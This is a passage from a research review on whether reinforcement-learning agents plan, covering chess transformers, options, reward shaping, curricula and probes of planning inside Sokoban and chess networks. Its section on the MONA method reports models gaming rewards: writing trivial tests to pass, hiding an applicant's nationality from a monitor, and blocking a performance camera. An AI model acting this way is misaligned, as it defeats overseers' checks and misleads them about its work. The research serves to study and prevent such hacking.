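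Learned values are never exact. At the start, the comparison is guaranteed to be correct only if each estimate is within about 0.013 of the true value. Two moves from the treasure, it is still correct with errors of up to 0.085. Distant rewards therefore require more accurate estimates, at least when γ is this low. Search helps because it relies less on the estimates. If they are wrong by at most ε, looking k steps ahead with a perfect model reduces the maximum error to γᵏε. For ten steps at γ = 0.9, that is about a third of ε.

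### How value spreads back from the treasure

Many algorithms learn values by adjusting each state's estimate toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α = 1, all estimates start at 0, and the treasure counts as 1. An agent that reaches the treasure for the first time changes only the estimate for the last square before it, because every earlier square led to one whose estimate was still 0. If the agent takes the shortest route each time, each further success gives a nonzero estimate to one more square back along the route.

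| Successful attempts | Where value has reached | Estimate there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last square before the treasure | 0.90 |
| 7 | Doorway | 0.48 |
| 13 | Key | 0.25 |
| 20 | Start | 0.12 |

Success also becomes easier as the agent learns. After seven successes, an agent that happens to go through the door can follow rising values to the treasure. An algorithm that stores the successful attempt and updates its squares in reverse order can learn values for the whole route from just one success.

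Once the agent has also learned the values of squares off the shortest route, it can behave as if it understood the lock. The square in front of the door has a value of 0.43 with the key but only 0.15 without it, because the agent would have to walk five moves back to fetch the key. An agent that arrives without the key turns around because the values rise toward the key, without predicting that the door will stay shut.

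These values are tied to one set of rewards. If the rewards change, the agent has to learn new values or search. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, avoids some of this work. It stores M(s,s′), the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit state s′ after starting in s, and combines it with the reward R(s′) for being there:

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)R(s′)

For an agent that takes the shortest route, the entries from the start are 0.122 for the treasure and 0.254 for the doorway. If a designer adds a reward of 2 for reaching the doorway, the start is worth 0.122 + 2 × 0.254 = 0.63, and the agent can work this out without new practice. But the entries describe where the agent's old policy goes, so they don't help if the treasure moves to a corner that the policy never visits, and they are wrong if someone moves the doorway.

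### Chess without explicit search

Chess is a hard test for learned values, because almost every game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that uses search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one at a time.

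The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters. Given a position and a legal move, it estimates the chance of winning. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. This is the one-step comparison from the Bellman argument. Memorization can't explain its success at chess puzzles, since only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

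In fast games on Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895 against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues describe 2895 as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because online ratings are much higher than in-person ratings and nobody has tested such networks at classical time controls. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs.

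| Program | Searches while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. The programs differ in their training and in the information they receive about the game, so the clearest comparison is between Leela with and without search, where search adds 440 rating points. The transformer is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. By the usual rating formula, Stockfish would score about 91 percent against it.

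Some of the transformer's weaknesses come from its inputs and training targets. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. It also sometimes drifted between winning plans. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100 percent chance of winning, so mate in three scored no better than mate in five. The treasure grid has the same problem at γ = 1, where the values don't show which route is shorter. To stop the drifting, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all seemed certain to win, so the program relied on some search in won positions. A chess master who looked at its games also found occasional tactical mistakes.

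Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn a good approximation of a complex search algorithm but not yet a perfect copy, which may require more than larger networks. Their approach still depended on search, which Stockfish did in advance to produce the training data.

Later networks have narrowed the gap. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed around the geometry of the board and trained on games that Leela had played against itself with search. The model has 191 million parameters and does no search beyond comparing the positions after each legal move. It scored 2466 in a tournament where the network of Ruoss and colleagues scored 2299, and it solved 97.2 percent of the puzzles, compared with 94.2 percent for their network. But search still helped. Versions of Leela that combined such networks with tree search beat Stockfish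 in several computer chess events.

Miłosz and colleagues trained a released Leela network further through self-play without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, while its playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved the most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to how well a network plays whole games.

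Even a strong network can miss what a one-move search would find. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a position where White can checkmate immediately with the queen. Leela's network gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 percent. They traced the mistake partly to the network putting too much weight on a defensive consideration involving one pawn.

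### Unfamiliar positions

A search program can calculate afresh in an unfamiliar position, while a network has to rely on what it learned from other positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how much this matters. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's best moves, after removing from the training data every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens.

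On ordinary test positions, the network chose Stockfish's top move 56 percent of the time. This fell to 30 percent on positions with extra pieces, although 97 percent of its moves were still legal, and to 2 percent on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. Agreement with Stockfish can understate how well the network plays when a position has many good moves. Puzzles usually have only one, and on these the network did almost as well with unfamiliar sets of pieces (68 percent) as with ordinary ones (71 percent).

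Whole games give a clearer result. The researchers entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, all of which search. It came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, and last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a 2025 paper, finds that the network of Ruoss and colleagues also falls closer to amateur level in Chess960. On Lichess, however, the network that Mészáros and colleagues trained had nearly the same rating in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). They suggest this is because human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so shuffling the pieces makes the game harder for them too.

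None of these networks runs a search program when it plays, but their layers could still do some searching to produce the estimates. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer might carry out successive search steps in successive layers. Among networks of equal size, one with 2 layers solved 55 percent of puzzles and one with 16 layers solved 81 percent, while 32 layers brought no further gain. This is weak evidence of search, because depth also helps with other computations, although other researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a Leela network. A value function is defined by what it estimates, so the network could produce the estimate by recognizing a pattern or by trying out a few replies internally.

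### One decision for many steps

An agent can also look less far ahead if each of its decisions covers more time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a course of action that can last many steps an *option*. It has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent can start it;
- a policy, which chooses the individual actions;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

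In one example, an agent can start the option of opening a door wherever there is a door. Following the option's policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option ends when the door is open, and the agent then chooses another.

Options have values too. If option o lasts k steps and ends in state s_k, then

Q\*(s,o) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × max over o′ of Q\*(s_k,o′) ]

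This is the Bellman equation with a whole option in place of one action, so the agent can again choose by comparing values.

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, and the agent can complete it by using 20 skills in a row, each lasting 50 steps. With four actions per step, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², sequences of actions. If the agent chooses from ten skills each time, there are 10²⁰ sequences of skills. That is still far too many to try, but value has to spread back through only 20 decisions instead of 1,000. Search also takes less computation, since looking three skills ahead covers 150 steps and involves only 1,000 combinations.

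This assumes that the agent already has the skills. Finding one exact sequence of 50 actions by trial and error could take 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, attempts, so an agent rewarded only at the end of the whole task is very unlikely to learn the skills.

### Skills learned by predicting actions

Networks can form such skills by learning to predict what other agents do. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, trained networks on recordings of agents that visited colored locations in a set order. Some agents moved through a grid world, and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The networks learned to predict each agent's next action and observation. The recordings didn't label the agents' destinations, but in the grid world a simple classifier could identify the current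 destination from the network's internal activity.

The researchers then trained a small controller for each destination, which changed the activity halfway through the network. By switching these controllers on in the right sequence, they could make the network complete longer routes that visited destinations in orders it had never seen. They also trained a second network, the metacontroller, to find the skills without labels. On the robot recordings, it learned to switch skills almost exactly when the robot changed destination.

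These skills made it possible to learn from a very sparse reward. The agent was rewarded only for completing a new sequence, which the trained network did by chance about once in a million attempts, so GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models, learned nothing. Reinforcement learning over the metacontroller's skills reached a high success rate. A version that chose a skill again at every step also started with a fairly high success rate but failed to improve. Skills that last more than one step therefore seem to have helped with credit assignment as well as exploration.

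Kobayashi and colleagues caution that these were controlled experiments, and the tasks were already built from separate destinations. The skills came from predicting the actions of competent agents, not from the sparse reward. A network may represent its next destination without having compared it with others, so this is evidence of temporal abstraction but not of internal search.

### Shortening the horizon

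Park and colleagues tested both substitutes in the robot experiments, using up to a billion steps of data, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Standard methods stopped improving well short of solving the tasks. The researchers tried to fix this by updating each value estimate from a state many steps later, which shortened the chain of estimates. They also tried to simplify the policy by splitting it into a higher level that picks a subgoal and a lower level that moves toward it.

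Linked estimates can agree closely with each other and still be wrong. On the combination locks, updating from the next step and updating from 64 steps ahead left similar mismatches between linked estimates, but the one-step estimates were much further from the truth, and the difference grew with distance from the goal. Errors can add up across links, and a 1,000-step path takes 1,000 one-step links but only about 16 links of 64 steps. If every link adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total is 10 with one-step links and about 0.16 with 64-step links.

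Longer updates alone improved results on many of the robot tasks. Splitting the policy helped on others, and no method made any progress on the eight-cube task without that split. The paper's own method, SHARSA, combines longer updates with a split policy. A network trained on the recorded behavior generates several subgoals, a value function selects the best, and the lower level carries it out. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered them all.

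Shortening the horizon can also discard necessary information. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove this in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* for agents that learn only from segments of H steps. In one example, the agent's first choice determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, but the steps in between look the same either way. If the segments leave out the first choice and the ending, the agent can't learn which choice is better, no matter how much data it has.

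In another example, a greedy action earns 1 at each of H + 1 steps but triggers a large penalty afterward. With H = 10 and a penalty of 100, an agent that is always greedy ends with −89, while a patient one ends with 0. An agent that counts only the first 11 rewards will choose the greedy action.

The proof doesn't show that the methods of Park and colleagues must fail in this way. Those methods add a learned value at the end of each segment, which can carry back information from later segments. In the greedy example, the agent could learn that states following a greedy action have low values, but only if it can tell those states apart from the others. Nidadala and Guthi present their result as a complement to the experiments, and argue that good benchmark scores don't prove that shortening the horizon is safe in general.

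### When skills don't fit together

As with subgoals, small failure rates compound along a chain of skills. If each of 20 skills succeeds 95 percent of the time and any failure ruins the task, the agent completes it only 36 percent of the time.

A skill can also succeed in a way that prevents the next one from starting. Sutton and colleagues define a sequence of two options so that the agent skips the second if the first ends outside the second's initiation set. In Sokoban, for example, a skill might push one box onto its target but leave another stuck in a corner, where no later skill can free it.

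Values can prevent this if they account for the state in which each skill ends, because the agent can then avoid endings that leave it stuck. Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can do better by interrupting a skill when another has become more valuable. But both remedies require accurate values for combinations of skills, including combinations the agent has never tried. Where it lacks those values, it may still have to search, though over 20 decisions instead of 1,000.

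## Do intermediate rewards, curricula and demonstrations remove the need to plan?

People can help an agent learn a long task by rewarding progress, letting it practice the end of the task before the beginning, or showing it how an expert does the task. Several well-known successes on very long games relied on such help. If this help makes long tasks easy to learn, networks might be less likely to learn internal search.

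### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Rewards for progress can backfire. In a case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving toward a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward over and over. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

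F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the terms in between cancel. If the potential is zero once the attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy is still the best. With γ = 1, for example, a loop back to the same state earns exactly nothing extra. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, any other change to the rewards can lead to a worse policy in some tasks.

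How much shaping helps depends on the potential. The ideal choice is the true optimal value V\*, which makes the total reward for a move

r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)

This reward is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, so an agent that considers only its next reward will act optimally. On the treasure grid, the agent can therefore learn the 20-move task one move at a time. With γ = 0.9, a first step toward the key earns 0 and a step away from it earns about −0.023.

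But a designer who knows V\* has already solved the task. In practice, the designer has to guess V\*. A natural guess for the treasure grid is a potential based on the distance to the treasure, ignoring the wall. That potential would draw the agent to the wall and penalize it for going back to get the key, so the agent would still have to find out about the key for itself.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping produces the same updates as giving the learner suitable initial value estimates. Shaping therefore changes where learning starts, but it doesn't determine whether the finished policy is reactive or uses search.

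### Shaping and pretraining on benchmark tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the effective horizon predicts how much reward shaping and pretraining speed up learning. They made 77 shaped versions of the 33 MiniGrid tasks in BRIDGE, using potentials based on the distance to the goal, the number of open doors and the number of objects the agent had picked up. They also trained PPO on 82 Atari and Procgen tasks, starting from pretrained policies. They had pretrained the Atari policies to copy human players and the Procgen policies on other levels.

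A pretrained policy can shorten the effective horizon because it finds rewards more often than random play does. On the 50-stage combination lock, for example, a policy that makes each choice correctly 90 percent of the time succeeds about once in 190 attempts.

The table compares the predicted and actual changes in the amount of practice needed. The last column shows the typical error from predicting that the help made no difference.

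| Help and algorithm | Correlation of predicted and actual change | Typical error (factor) | Typical error if predicting no change (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping, PPO | 0.48 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Shaping, deep Q-network | 0.35 | 12 | 1.9 |
| Pretrained policy, PPO | 0.57 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The table only partly supports Laidlaw and colleagues' description of these predictions as accurate. The effective horizon helped predict which tasks would change most, but it was worse at predicting the size of the change than assuming no change. For the deep Q-network with shaping, the older effective planning window had a higher correlation, 0.70.

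The last column also shows that the help typically had a small effect. Shaping changed the amount of practice PPO needed by a factor of only 1.3. However, the results include only tasks that an algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so they exclude any task it solved only with shaping.

Some of the errors may arise because the effective horizon does not account for generalization. In a 30-step version of Pong without any help, the effective horizon predicted that learning would take about 5 billion steps, but PPO and the deep Q-network each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks learned to hit the ball once and then reused that skill in later rounds.

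### Learning Montezuma's Revenge backward

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, swing on a rope and jump over a skull to get the first key. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent with PPO and one recording of a person playing the game.

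The agent began each attempt from a point in the recording, at first very close to the end, and learned to play from there rather than copy the recorded moves. When at least 20 percent of attempts scored as well as the person had from that point, the researchers moved the starting point slightly earlier. The agent therefore had only a short stretch to learn before it reached a part of the game it could already play. Eventually it started from the beginning.

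Learning a task backwards from its end avoids the exponential number of steps that random exploration needs. If an agent facing a combination lock with N stages learns the last choice first, then the one before it, and so on, each choice takes about N steps to learn, for a total of about N². For N = 50, that is 2,500 steps instead of about 10¹⁵. Salimans and Chen confirmed this difference between quadratic and exponential growth in experiments with a similar task, a walk along a cliff.

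In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes of play, more than the 71,500 in the recorded demonstration. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that the researchers hadn't known would reappear after a while. PPO thus learned to play a long game with sparse rewards without using a world model or a hand-written search.

But the recording was partly the product of a search. Salimans and Chen were novices at the game and made the recording with a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. The agent saw only the path that worked, so it didn't have to repeat their search.

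The policy also depended heavily on the game going as expected. When the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action 25 percent of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. The researchers say that such disturbances seem to hurt human players too, but less. The method worked much worse on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. It also requires a simulator that can restart from any recorded moment.

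### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps. They rewarded winning and also things that human players generally consider good, such as collecting gold and staying alive. Before various adjustments, each player received a reward of 5 for a win and 0.006 for each unit of gold, so collecting about 830 gold earned as much reward as winning.

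These rewards only loosely followed the potential-based form, so they weren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. But Berner and colleagues found them important for successful training. In 2019 the agent beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public.

The researchers also gave distant rewards more weight as training went on. In one experiment, they took an agent trained with a discount horizon of three minutes (about 1,350 steps) and continued training it with longer horizons. Its win rate kept rising as the horizon grew, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though with diminishing returns. Berner and colleagues conclude that training can assign credit accurately over thousands of steps. This result is about learning, and a reactive policy could also have benefited from the longer horizon.

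OpenAI Five chose its actions during the game without a hand-written search. Its recurrent network carried information from one step to the next, so it could have done some planning internally. It also predicted which enemy towers its characters would help destroy. In one game against the champions, this prediction rose as two characters attacked a tower and fell to zero when opponents chased them away. Berner and colleagues describe this as a change of plan, but by Bush and colleagues' standard, predicting one's own actions is not enough to count as planning.

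The researchers did use search to choose characters before each game. A separate program looked for the choice with the best worst-case outcome, using the network's estimated chance of winning for each of the 4.9 million possible pairs of teams.

AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, relied more on human examples. DeepMind (2019) first trained it to imitate human games, and this alone let it beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning against a varied group of other agents then improved it. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the final version ranked above 99.8 percent of rated human players. Berner and colleagues note that training also used statistics from human games to guide decisions such as what order to construct buildings in. AlphaStar therefore didn't have to discover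 good opening strategies from wins and losses alone.

### Rewarding the steps of a language model

Researchers can train a language model by scoring only its final result or by scoring each step. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If only fully correct solutions are rewarded, one attempt in 1,024 receives a reward on average. If a grader marks every step, nearly every attempt contains some correct steps to reinforce.

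However, scoring each step doesn't stop the model from learning strategies that span several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning still makes an early step more likely if it leads to higher rewards later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this connection between steps. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the model to choose the action that maximizes

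rᴵ(s,a) + rᴬ(s,a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. Future rewards don't count, as if γ were 0. If the approval were exactly Q\* − V\* and there were no separate immediate reward, the model would act optimally, just as with ideal shaping. With a less capable overseer, training encourages only the foresight that the overseer can recognize.

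MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in a way its designers don't want. In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers rewarded it for correct tests but didn't check whether the tests were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote much better code, as judged by separate high-quality tests.

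Farquhar and colleagues also studied a model that reviews loan applications under a monitor, and a grid-world agent that can block the camera measuring its performance. With ordinary training, the loan model learned to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes for later use, and the grid-world agent learned to block the camera so that it could score twice. MONA prevented both behaviours. But multi-step hacks could return when the approval depended on actual outcomes.

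MONA can't prevent hacks that take only one step, and it may stop a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for 2025 systems.

MONA also doesn't rule out internal search. A step lasts until the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so it can contain a long stretch of reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues point out that myopic training can produce behavior that works over longer periods, just as training to predict the next word produces coherent paragraphs. A model might even learn to look ahead because of the approval, since if the overseer judges actions by their likely consequences, working out those consequences is one way to find an action the overseer will approve.

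### Does easier training mean less search?

The best argument that this help reduces search is that a network may first learn to react well enough to earn nearly all the available reward, which leaves it little to gain from learning to search. This is plausible for tasks like the treasure grid, where a small table of reactions is enough. But the best policy for such tasks doesn't need search even without the help.

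If a task is varied enough, even ideal shaping doesn't remove the need for computation at run time. In the one-player hash game with a random starting string, for example, ideal shaped rewards based on V\* would give the agent immediate, exact feedback on every letter in training. But the agent will almost never see the same string twice, so it still has to compute hashes to choose the last few letters.

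Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent was rewarded for pushing boxes onto targets and penalized for pushing them off. With γ = 1, these rewards and penalties are potential-based shaping, where the potential is the number of boxes on targets. The network still met the researchers' conditions for planning, which is some evidence that frequent rewards for progress don't prevent a network from learning to plan. It might have planned more, or less, if it had been rewarded only for finishing the board.

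The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues doesn't predict less search either. Suppose shaping or demonstrations have the same effect as doubling the training budget in the earlier example from 1,000 to 2,000 bits. With 40 kinds of task, reactions improve from 15 to 40 bits per task, but the best amount of search remains 20 bits. With 100 kinds, the best amount of search rises from 31.6 to 44.7 bits, because the smaller budget had been limiting it. Shaping or demonstrations could also increase search because an agent that never earns a reward may learn nothing, including how to search.

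Demonstrations could either remove the need to plan or encourage an agent to learn planning. An agent can memorize one route through one maze, but if it sees a planner's routes through thousands of different mazes, learning to plan may be the easiest way to predict them all. However, a demonstration usually shows the planner's actions without the options it rejected. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, which learned from a searching program's evaluations, may or may not search internally.

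An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would train identical networks on the same puzzles, some with only a final reward and others with shaping, a backward curriculum or demonstrations. They would train each kind on a single board and on many thousands, then look for plans inside equally skilled networks and alter those plans to see whether the networks' actions changed. If the added help reduces search, the networks that received it should rely less on internal plans. If variety of boards matters more, the main difference should be between networks trained on one board and those trained on many.

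None of the experiments with shaping, curricula, demonstrations or approval made this comparison. They measured how quickly agents learned, how well they performed or whether they hacked their rewards. The Sokoban study looked for plans inside a network, but it didn't vary the rewards to see whether the planning changed.

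## Have networks trained on long tasks been found to search internally?

Researchers have found planning inside a few game-playing networks. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, where they have read a network's plans from its internal activity, changed those plans and traced much of the computation that builds them. They also have good evidence that a chess network looks several moves ahead. But neither case shows that the network learned to plan because its task was long.

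### A network that benefits from waiting

In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board with walls, and some pushes can't be undone. An attempt ends after about 120 steps, and the median solution to the standard training boards takes 30.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that most later studies use. Each of its three layers has a memory grid with one cell for each square of the board. Each cell holds 32 numbers, which the network updates mainly from the cells around it. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. It has no built-in search procedure, and the researchers trained it with an ordinary model-free method.

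After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 percent of new boards, while networks with a built-in structure for planning solved only 56 to 84 percent. Guez and colleagues then made the trained DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each attempt, which gave it more computation but no new information. Its success rate on medium-difficulty boards rose by about 5 percent. A planner should benefit from extra time and a table of reactions would not, but extra computation could also help a network for other reasons, so this test can't settle whether the DRC plans.

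### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues studied the activity inside a DRC that solved 97.3 percent of new boards. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that the agent would never do so.

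The smallest probes read a single cell and have only 160 parameters, so they can hardly compute a solution by themselves. Slightly larger probes, which read a three-by-three patch of cells, scored 0.92 to 0.94 on the four push directions, where 1 is perfect. The same kind of probe scored only about 0.4 when it was given the board instead of the network's activity.

When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. To see how these routes develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the arrows matched the agent's later behavior more and more closely.

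Some boards also suggest that the network evaluates its plans. In one, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few rounds later, it switched to a longer route. In other cases, it planned to push two boxes to the same target, then chose a different target for one. It also changed its plan when the researchers added a wall across the route. These examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it, because the researchers designed the boards to make the plans easy to see.

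Bush and colleagues also used probes to test whether the network stores its plan as a list of its next actions in order. They rejected this idea because probes for actions up to ten steps ahead did only a little better with the network's activity than with the board alone.

### Changing the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To test whether the plans affect behavior, Bush and colleagues designed boards with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity by adding patterns the probes had learned, marking squares on the short route as "never" and pointing the agent or the box toward the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength. They counted a success only if the agent solved the board by the long route.

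| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | With random patterns | Box takes the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each type had 200 boards, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The learned patterns did better on average than the random ones at every layer, though the random patterns gave very uneven results.

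The researchers also examined the network every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. It began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its plans well, as one would expect if it uses that time to improve the plans.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard boards. Their probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they tried to redirect a box, it went in the chosen direction 49 percent of the time, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked 82.5 percent of the time. Many of the failures seem to be cases where the new direction would have left the box stuck.

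The agent also sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these loops occur in the first five steps. The network's plans are worse than usual when a loop starts, and they improve about 60 percent faster during loops than at other times. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. The network thus seems to have learned to gain time to plan before it makes a move it can't undo.

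### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In many of them, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction. Other channels do the same for the agent's own movements, and some combine several directions. Together, 59 channels hold future moves. Erasing what these 59 had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for a random 37 of the 59.

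The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It marks possible first moves next to the boxes and the agent, and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. Learned weights extend these fragments a little at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favor straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these values back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take its place.
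4. If two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

Some channels store moves for later. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the agent has made the first.

The weights in step 2 encode where a box ends up after a push, so they are part of a world model that the network learned from reward alone. They also explain why the agent tends to choose short routes even though the values don't measure length. A shorter route usually connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses the other routes. Taufeeque and colleagues used this effect to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

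Whether to call this search depends on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the highest-valued one. They looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The benefit of extra time also didn't correlate with the number of positions a standard search program had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

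The 2025 paper describes the same network as a mesa-optimizer because the values in its channels act like a learned value function. The mechanism proposes routes, rejects those that run into obstacles and uses the rest to choose the agent's moves. This counts as internal search in a broad sense, although the mechanism compares fragments of routes square by square rather than whole plans. It is less clear that the channel values amount to the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer.

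### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that chooses moves in Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's tree search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

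The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares. The researchers replaced the activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered board, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right first move. The square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activity in one of the middle layers typically cut a 50 percent probability of choosing the right move to about 13 percent. Excluding the square that differed between the two boards and the square where the first move would land, the most important other square had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

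They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. The link is a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind, yet in over a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. A simple probe given the first move predicted where the third would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

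Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play, and they chose puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested for such comparisons using 609 puzzles that have an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it had considered both. Cruz also found signs of the fifth and seventh moves in the network, although the probes became less accurate with distance and the seventh seemed close to the limit. The results varied a lot with the type of position. For example, the component that carries information backward mattered most when the opponent replied by capturing the piece that had just moved.

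Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it found the right move in a middle layer but chose a different one at the end. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. In 97 percent of the puzzles, the network's value estimate was also higher after the right move than after the one it chose.

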